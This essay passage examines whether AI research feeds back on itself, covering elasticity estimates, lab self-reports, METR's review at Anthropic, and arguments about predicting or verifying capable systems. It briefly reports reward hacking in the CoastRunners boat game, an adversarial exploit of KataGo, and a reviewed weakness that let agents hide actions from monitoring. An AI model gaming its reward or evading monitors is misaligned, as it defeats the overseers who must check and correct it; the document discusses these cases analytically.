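The feedback loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow abilities, and distinguish them from the broad abilities that determine how much AI contributes to the economy. An AI system might become excellent at making training cheaper while barely improving at running a building site. That weakness would not slow the loop, because running a building site plays no part in finding better algorithms.

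Narrow abilities could even accelerate while broad ones reached a plateau. Suppose each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, but raises broad ability by only half the percentage that the previous doubling did. Efficiency then grows without limit, while broad ability levels off, as intelligence does in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains. This could happen if good data for practical work were scarce, since a more efficient training method cannot supply knowledge that nobody has recorded.

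Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. They expect it mainly in work that a program can check, such as software, games and mathematics. This fits the self-improvement experiments, which relied on such checks.

They admit that the division is a strong simplification. A system that searches for higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples and update its weights during use, which would help it in almost any job. Conversely, if the next large advance in algorithms requires judgement that narrow systems lack, even the narrow loop would stall.

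### What it means for a measure to become infinite

All of these models need a number for A, and researchers disagree on what it should measure. Sometimes the choice makes little difference. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too. Someone who plots the logarithm will therefore predict the same date, although growth may no longer look faster than exponential on that scale.

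The models based on Jones's equation mostly avoid the problem of measuring intelligence because they use efficiency instead. If efficiency (A) becomes infinite in such a model, it produces an unlimited supply of AI researchers, each no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But unlimited computing power might not help with work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

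A measure can also become infinite because a system stops making mistakes. Engineers often measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. Similarly, a system that fails at one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure. If it fails at one in a thousand, it completes about a thousand, and if it never fails, the number is infinite. The success rate stays finite over the same progress, rising from 90% to 99.9% to 100%.

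Physicists once had a similar problem with black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description contained an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate, behaves somewhat like the time between failures. Ord warns that a system's time horizon could become infinite even if the system were less intelligent than a person. Such a system could perfectly complete tasks of the kind in METR's test, however long they were, but it might still need far more examples than a person to learn something new, or be unable to keep learning on the job.

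## How strong the feedback loop is in 2026

A feedback loop accelerates by itself if its total elasticity is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues used published data to estimate how close AI research had come to that threshold by September 2026. They measured AI ability with Epoch AI's index and concluded that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point and think the gain is rising.

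One point is a small step. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

### Where the 15% comes from

The calculation multiplies three elasticities, one for each step of the loop:

$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

The 1 is for the step from research to algorithms, and means that a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues infer this from growth rates. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so reaching a given level of ability has taken about a third as much training compute as the year before. Research effort, which combines staff with the compute they use, has also roughly tripled each year.

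The 6.5 is for the step from algorithms to ability. Models trained with three times as much compute score about 7 points higher on the index (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 3). Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms three times as efficient would raise the score by the same amount.

The unknown, ε, is how much one more index point adds to research effort. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

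Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient, which raises the index by 7 points. Ideas are now harder to find, so the next tripling will take as long as the last one only if research effort has tripled too. The loop sustains an acceleration if those 7 points more than triple research effort without any new staff or chips. At 9% a point, they don't quite double it. (The 15% is a logarithmic rate. Compounded point by point, the threshold is closer to 17%.)

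The 9% comes from a survey. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, its programming agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

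$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point.

### Weak points in the calculation

Researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. The table below keeps the other inputs fixed and replaces the threefold figure with other published estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining, small models | 42% |
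| 2.5 times | Pretraining, the largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of training | 13% |
| 10 times | All of training | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough, but there is some reason to doubt that estimate. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which should add 9 or 10 points a year to the index at the rate Cunningham and colleagues use. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the total would be 16 or 17 points a year. If they became ten times as efficient, it would be 24 or 25. The best score has risen by about 14 to 16 points a year, which is much closer to the first total. This is a loose check, because outsiders know little about the training compute of models since 2024.

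Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. It gave no starting share, so we can infer only that the share was at most 1% six months earlier. If total effort now grows fivefold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

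The method for calculating the return on research also assumes steady growth. If the loop had begun to accelerate, that assumption would be false, so the calculation is least reliable in the situation it is meant to detect.

The threshold of 6.5 depends on better algorithms being as useful as more chips. If the best algorithms only help in ever larger training runs, as Gundlach's results suggest, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would gain fewer points from them, and the threshold would be higher.

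The survey is the weakest input. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and gave little weight to its staff survey, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier evidence that people judge their own speedup badly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also comes from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

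But the average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each of them would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to grow as models improve, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They also describe a way to estimate ε without relying on self-reported productivity. It treats a better model as equivalent to a larger number of AI workers. Older data suggest that a gain of one index point is equivalent to having 16% to 35% more workers. The effect on research as a whole then depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI. At 35%, that share would have to be about half for the loop to reach the threshold, and at 16% the loop would fall slightly short even if the entire budget went to running AI.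 Laboratories don't publish this share. The estimate of how many extra workers a better model is worth comes from a 2023 study, so it may be badly out of date for today's agents.

### Why Naam's estimate is lower

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argued in a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to become 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to become only about 1.8 times stronger.

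Much of the difference can come from how one treats the fourfold survey result. Cunningham and colleagues use it for all of research, as a generous upper bound, and find that the loop falls short even then. But faster engineers don't make experiments run faster. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the rest of the inputs stay the same, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only about 1.6:

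$$4^{1/3} \approx 1.6$$

That is 3% per point instead of 9%, and the loop would have to be five times stronger to reach the threshold. If the true gain for staff were twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, it would have to be almost eleven times stronger. Corrections this large are enough to turn the smaller shortfall into the larger one. They matter more than the choice between the two headline figures, since both camps agree that the loop was below the threshold on the data they had.

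Naam also puts more weight on what AI does without help. He points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, sorted by how long each would take a person. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

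On METR's software tasks, the equivalent figure for Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam accepts that the two sets of tasks are different, but he takes the gap as a reason not to infer research ability from benchmarks, which seems right. The flat line from January to July is harder to interpret, because researchers may give a better model harder work of the same nominal length. A loop that includes people can also speed up even if AI rarely finishes anything alone.

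### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic uses its own models to classify its AI research tasks by how much of the work Claude does. In a September 2026 post, the company reported that Claude "led" 26% of them in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the tasks Claude leads. Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously.

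The rise from under 1% to 26% could have a modest effect on the pace of research. If the tasks that Claude leads made up 26% of the work and now took no time, while everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from AI's help with the tasks that people still lead.

Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small language model. It reports speedups of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A program can time the resulting code, but a laboratory's progress also depends on choosing what to train, where the reported gains are smaller. In another Anthropic comparison, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

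OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the 15-minute figure, since people can step in along the way under this definition.

Two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers two models, Astra and Sol, and includes an assessment of AI self-improvement. According to the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Astra is the first model released outside the company to meet OpenAI's "High" threshold in this category, and Sol does not meet it. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined "High" as roughly equivalent to giving each of its researchers a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model can meet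 that definition without being able to run the feedback loop by itself.

The companies reported all of these figures themselves. They chose the tasks and definitions, and they have commercial reasons to look advanced and regulatory reasons to look safe.

Independent evidence is more limited. *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), cited by Cunningham and colleagues, describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

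### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence came after both the calibration and Naam's post. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, up to late October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team saw test results for unreleased models and records on compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

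The Indian Express reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other laboratories' models lowers it to 1.4.

Estimates of the loop's strength also depend on the newest models. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling of pace. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Public models alone would therefore have shown less acceleration.

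METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, because compute had not started to grow any faster. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's contribution would have been about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

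In informal Slack polls, employees using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Still, the gap between that figure and the company-wide speedup of 1.9 suggests that little of a personal speedup may reach the company's overall progress, which is another reason to think the fourfold figure is too high for research as a whole.

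ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defends the company's heavy redactions to METR's report. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own.

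METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It has also disagreed with Anthropic, which said in August that its models were below its early warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold.

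### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

Unlike Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, Anthropic's measures the pace of progress. Anthropic counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if AI is a plausible cause and progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

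A laboratory could cross that line even if its feedback loop had an elasticity well below 1. Suppose its models used to gain 14 points a year and AI tools raise this to 27. If the gain stays at 27 for the next two years, AI has doubled the pace once. If it rises to 50 and then to 100, the acceleration is compounding. METR's data cover about one year of faster progress, which is too short to tell these cases apart. Anthropic's compute also grew throughout, so the data cannot show whether the pace would keep rising with a fixed stock of chips.

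Cotra calculates that, on a naive extrapolation, compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends on the acceleration compounding, which METR has not established. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its team changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and has little confidence in this finding.

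The index could mislead in either direction. It consists of easily checked tasks, on which AI improves fastest, so it may overstate the gain in broader abilities. The years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. But automating more kinds of research could speed up progress beyond the trend.

### Readings that would settle the question

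Sarma and colleagues found that no leading laboratory or hardware company reports systematically on how much of its AI research it has automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The last measure matters most for the feedback loop, because AI could write all of a laboratory's code while every important advance still came from people.

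Cunningham and colleagues suggest data that companies could publish without revealing much, such as how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI. They also propose a cheap survey of research managers on how much more progress a team would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from more researchers alone but a great deal from both together, compute would be the bottleneck, and adding many AI researchers would not help much.

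The most direct test would be for a laboratory to assign teams at random to an older or a newer model, with the same staff and compute, and compare how much research they complete. If the newer model scored 3 points higher, its teams would need to complete about 60% more research to reach the threshold. At a gain of 9% per point, they would complete about 30% more. A result above the threshold would show that the loop can accelerate by itself for now. For the acceleration to continue, later results would also have to exceed the threshold, since bottlenecks can weaken the loop as it runs.

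Without such an experiment, one can watch the pace of improvement if a laboratory's compute and staff stop growing. If each new generation brings the same improvement in less time than the last, the loop is sustaining its own acceleration. If improvements take longer and longer, the loop is fading, and progress depended on the growing inputs. A plateau would mean that ability stops rising across several generations, on tests that still have plenty of unsolved problems. A few months without gains on Epoch AI's index would not be enough to show this, and neither would a stall in one laboratory's public releases, since METR's estimate relied on models that the public had never used.

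## Whether a more capable system is harder to predict

Measuring the feedback loop could show how fast AI systems improve, but not what a more capable system will do. According to an old argument, systems must become harder to predict as they improve, because anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play just as well.

The idea comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of trying to write about a human with amplified intelligence. An editor told him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story. A writer can call a character a genius, but can't invent plans that only a genius would think of. Vinge wrote in *Technological Singularity* (1993) that writers who extrapolate technology run into "an opaque wall across the future".

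Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the idea to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If its programmers had known where it would move in every position, they could have played at least as well by making those moves themselves. They couldn't play that well, so they can't have known its move in every position.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns this into a proof by contradiction:

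1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

### Testing the proof

The proof works only if "accurately predict" means predicting every decision, so it is compatible with a person who foresees nearly all of them. Even a beginner can guess a chess engine's move when it has only one legal move or can take a queen for free. Someone who predicts each move with a probability of 95% would miss two moves out of 40 on average and get the whole game right only 13% of the time. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

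The third step assumes that the person predicts by their own thinking. A reader of Arbital's page objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. A second computer running the same program could do it in time, even if its owner didn't know the rules of chess. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this, since it covers only prediction "without machine aid". A copy is less useful for predicting a system that acts in the world, because it needs the same inputs as the original, and nobody has those in advance.

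A person could also predict a system's decisions by relying on the system to announce them honestly. If a superintelligent system published its plan for the day and kept to it, a child could predict its actions without being able to devise the plan.

The principle also doesn't apply where perfect play is possible. A careful child can play noughts and crosses as well as a superintelligence could. In 2007, researchers at the University of Alberta proved that draughts ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, and their program Chinook has been unbeatable since.

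Low ability doesn't make a system predictable either. A program that moves at random plays terribly, yet nobody can foresee its moves. Yampolskiy also quotes a less obvious case, in which a system is worse than people overall but hard to predict because it searches among options that people handle badly.

So the argument supports the narrower claim that, in a game too complicated for perfect play, nobody can foresee every move of a much better player by unaided thought. This depends on the difference in ability, not on whether either side is still learning. A chess engine that nobody has updated for ten years is as hard for an amateur to predict as it was when it was new. A child learning noughts and crosses improves every day, but her parents can usually predict her moves.

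### Knowing the result without the moves

In chess, people can often predict the winner without predicting the moves. Yudkowsky explains why in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He can't tell Kasparov's play from that of an ordinary grandmaster, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore has to be a belief that Kasparov will probably win.

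He compares this to a ride to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict whether the driver will turn left or right at the next junction, but is confident of arriving. The passenger is confident because they know that the driver wants to reach the airport, is familiar with the city and plans well enough to get there.

*Vingean uncertainty* sharpens the contrast with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. A spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The spectator's forecast for any single turn is therefore the same for both players, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win the game and RandomBlue to lose. A strange move is probably a good one if Deep Blue plays it and a blunder if RandomBlue does.

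Greater ability can make the result of a game easier to predict. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. As an engine improves, an amateur can predict fewer of its moves but becomes more confident that it will win.

Some predictions may also be possible outside board games. Yampolskiy quotes two writers who thought that the future beyond Vinge's wall was partly predictable. Nick Bostrom suggested that the values of the people who build a superintelligence could indicate what kind of world it would create, and that competing systems would partly follow the logic of economics. Michael Nielsen pointed out that the laws of physics would still rule out some futures.

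Yampolskiy replies that most of the many ways to reach any goal are unsafe. A driver who reaches the airport on time may have run every red light. This hardly matters in chess, because the rules allow only certain moves and only the result counts. When a system runs a power grid, people also care how it reaches its goal, and they can't predict that from the goal alone. Bostrom's suggestion also assumes that developers can give a system the values they intend.

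### Programs that no checker can judge

Other arguments for unpredictability come from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot calculate. Imagine a checker that reads any program and always reports correctly whether it will do harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, does harm if the verdict is "harmless", and stops without doing harm if the verdict is "harmful". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses a construction of this kind to explain why no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system will always behave as intended.

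The idea goes back to Alan Turing. In 1936 he proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, derive their result about harm from it. They take any program T and input I, and build a new program with two steps:

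1. Run T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. Do something that harms humans.

The new program reaches the second step only if T finishes. A perfect harm checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general theorem in the early 1950s. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly sort all programs into those that have it and those that don't. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as its number of lines. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from the theorem that people might not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent.

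*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this use of Rice's theorem and argues that the theorem cannot in general settle whether a machine has a given trait. One reason for caution is that the theorem covers only the output a program gives for each input, while whether that output hurts anyone also depends on the world. The same command to open a valve could be harmless in one factory and cause a flood in another.

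The construction with T and I avoids this difficulty by assuming that the program contains a harmful step. To extend the argument to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any program.

### Checking one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, points out that engineers need to judge only the program they have written, not every possible program. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

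Someone can prove a fact about a program without being able to predict its course. Suppose a program starts with three £2 coins and two £1 coins. On each turn, a user decides whether the program swaps a £2 coin for a £1 coin or discards a £1 coin. The program stops when either kind of coin runs out. Nobody knows what the user will choose, so nobody can predict the sequence of turns. But the program starts with £8 and loses exactly £1 each turn, so it must stop within eight turns.

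Tools that search for such proofs automatically can handle software the size of a Windows device driver. The halting problem doesn't rule these tools out, because they are allowed to answer "unknown".

An early version of the paper on containment (Alfonseca and colleagues, 2016) gives the further example of "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. The best one known with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps. At that time, nobody had proved that about 40 others with irregular behaviour would run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration finished settling the five-state programs and proved that none runs for longer than that and then stops. No general procedure can determine whether programs of every size stop, but people could still do so for every program of one size. With six states, the record in 2016 was more than 10^36,534 steps.

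Busy beavers also show that this kind of unpredictability doesn't require intelligence. A program with five states is far simpler than a calculator app, yet nobody could guess its running time by reading it. The theorems apply to both simple and sophisticated programs, so they don't show that a more capable system is harder to predict. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* infers from the work of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel that sufficiently powerful AI models *will* behave unpredictably. This goes further than the theorems, which establish that some questions about some programs have no general answer, but not that the questions people ask about a particular model are among them.

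CSER's reply is not quite complete, because a single fixed program can be as hard to judge as all programs together if it runs any instructions it receives. Its input can then be any program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. It adds that humans with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but they don't choose one at random.

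Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restrictions would help, because a superintelligence that works on epidemics or climate change needs the state of the world as its input. They accept that approximate checks are possible, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. People already live with such risks. An example in the 2016 version is that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war.

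One possible restriction is a time limit. If a system must stop after a fixed number of steps and its inputs have a fixed length, a checker could in principle try every input. Melo and colleagues concede that this is hopeless in practice. A 40-character message takes 320 bits to store, so about 2 × 10^96 messages are possible, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

One proposal is to add a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless default, so nobody has to predict what the model will produce. The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter identifies bad outputs, and the hard part is specifying what counts as bad. The filter also checks each output separately, but an agent calls the model repeatedly, and a series of harmless steps can add up to something harmful.

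*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* appeared in 2025. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a time limit only makes it possible to check one fixed machine at one moment. No general procedure can determine whether a safe program will remain safe after it rewrites itself. Designers can restrict what the program may become, but Gumbau Mezquita argues that every such restriction reduces generality, speed of checking or certainty. That seems to describe the trade-off correctly, but it doesn't establish how much generality a useful system needs.

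### Why a settled system can still surprise

The weights of a released language model don't change, but its users keep sending it messages that nobody has tested. Suppose testers try 1,000 typical inputs and see no failures. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail up to about 3,000 times a day. This bound holds only if users' inputs resemble the testers', and often they don't.

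KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, shows how badly that assumption can fail. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of its games by getting KataGo to let large ring-shaped groups of stones die, although it didn't otherwise play Go well. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the method and beat a KataGo program in 14 of 15 games without help from a computer.

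Before this, anyone would have predicted that KataGo would beat an amateur, by the same reasoning that predicts a win for Deep Blue. The prediction was sound for the kinds of positions KataGo was trained on. It failed because an opponent searched for other kinds of positions, which required no change to KataGo.

A settled system can also achieve its objective in a way that nobody intended. For example, a robot rewarded for closing its gripper could do so without picking anything up. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, *CoastRunners*, in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but its score, which the program had been trained to maximise, was on average about 20% higher than human players'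 scores. A person who knew the reward but expected the program to race would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

### Why a changing system can be predictable

By contrast, a language model's average prediction error follows a smooth curve during training, even though its weights change at every step. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes forecasting the model's final loss on a body of code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute.

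Averaging explains part of this. An insurer can't predict which houses will catch fire, but if each of 10,000 houses has a 1% chance of catching fire in a given year, independently of the others, the insurer can expect about 100 fires, typically give or take 10. The loss is likewise an average over a huge number of tokens, so a surprise on any one of them hardly changes it. Averaging doesn't explain why the loss falls along such a regular curve as models grow. Researchers know about the curve mainly from observation, and it could bend in a run larger than any they have tried.

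Some systems can be predicted at a large scale even though their details can't be. Yampolskiy cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. The only way to learn the exact pattern of some automata is to run the program, but Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict the large-scale pattern of some of these by grouping cells into blocks and ignoring the detail.

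As with the AI agent at the simulated bank, though, a forecast of the average is little help in predicting any single case. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss but did not list what the model would be able to do.

### Sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected many cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability abruptly as they grew. They called an ability "emergent" if larger models had it and smaller ones lacked it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and the score jumped at 13 billion.

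Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the sudden jumps in ability seen in larger models, called emergent abilities, came largely from how the tests were scored. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two measures, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for sums with some digits right, GPT-3's improvement looked gradual.

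The arithmetic is the same as for the 1,000-token proof that a single wrong token ruins. If a model gets each of n steps right with probability p, its chance of success is

$$P = p^{\,n}$$

| Accuracy per step | Success on a ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

The rise from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24 percentage points to the success rate, and the slightly smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55. At 0.50, a test with 200 tasks would probably record no successes at all, and the model would seem to have no ability whatever. (The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't go back and correct them. Agents that test their own work can do better.)

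This explains how a smooth improvement can look sudden, but the jump still matters to users. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a model that gets most of the digits right. A researcher could have predicted the jump by tracking accuracy per step, but not by looking only at finished tasks, where scores would have stayed at zero until the jump.

Later work suggests that scoring is only part of the explanation. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain value, even with smoother scores. Schaeffer and other colleagues showed the same year that multiple-choice scores are particularly hard to predict. These scores depend on the probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one, and those probabilities are hard to forecast.

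Forecasting has still improved. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of public models in 2024 and found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed an S-shaped curve, which they could predict from weaker models. Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear earlier. In some cases, this let them predict whether a model with up to four times as much compute would have the ability without such training. Khatri and colleagues also forecast the second half of a reinforcement learning run.

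All of these methods need an existing test and results from earlier models, so they can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to measure. A fourfold increase in compute is also only about a year of growth at the recent rate.

### Settled or changing, predictable or not

Whether a system has settled and whether people can predict it are separate questions. The table below gives a real example of every combination, with "predictable" referring only to how well a system performs.

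| | Performance predictable | Performance not predictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled** | Chinook, which cannot lose at draughts from the normal starting position | The fixed version of KataGo, which could beat any human in ordinary play but lost to a program trained to exploit its weaknesses |
| **Changing** | GPT-4 during pretraining, whose final loss OpenAI forecast from much smaller runs | Dohare and colleagues' simulated ant, whose walking improved and then collapsed although its task stayed the same |

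## When self-improvement would make a system unpredictable

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because people had fixed the training method and the test in advance. A self-improving system could change either one. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as a separate category of risk because it could create new challenges for human control. Anthropic similarly warns that people may be more likely to lose control of AI systems that can fully build their own successors.

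People might lose the ability to predict a self-improving system at any of four main points: when new versions arrive faster than anyone can test them, when the system takes over evaluating its own changes, when its goals drift as one version builds the next, or when its rate of improvement becomes impossible to forecast.

### Versions that outrun the tests

If an evaluation takes four weeks and a new version appears every week, each result describes a system four versions old. In general,

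$$\text{lag in versions} = \frac{\text{evaluation time}}{\text{generation time}}$$

If a new version came out every day, the same evaluation would be 28 versions behind. Testers could say what the old version did and how well, but not whether the current one would do the same.

Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" for AI-written code because they can't check the agents' work in time. He would measure human oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. If that takes ten days, a laboratory that builds a new version every week will have built one or two more on top of the fault, and a laboratory that builds one every day will have built ten.

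Security reviews can also go out of date. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on a pilot review they had done of OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

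A long lag does little harm if successive versions are similar. Suppose the failure rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each weekly version. A test result four versions old is then only 0.4 points too low, and testers who know the trend can correct for it. That correction stops working if a new version suddenly gains an important ability. Ord expects self-improvement to make such jumps larger, which would give people less opportunity to learn from moderately powerful systems before very powerful ones arrive.

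A laboratory can also delay a release to test the model. The gap between the releases of GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November was long enough for a four-week evaluation. Delaying release helps less inside the laboratory, where an untested version may already be writing code or running experiments.

Testing might also get faster if AI systems did it. But some tests take a long time whoever runs them, such as a study of how people's use of a model changes over several months. For the other tests, people would have to trust an AI system's assessment of another AI system, or of itself.

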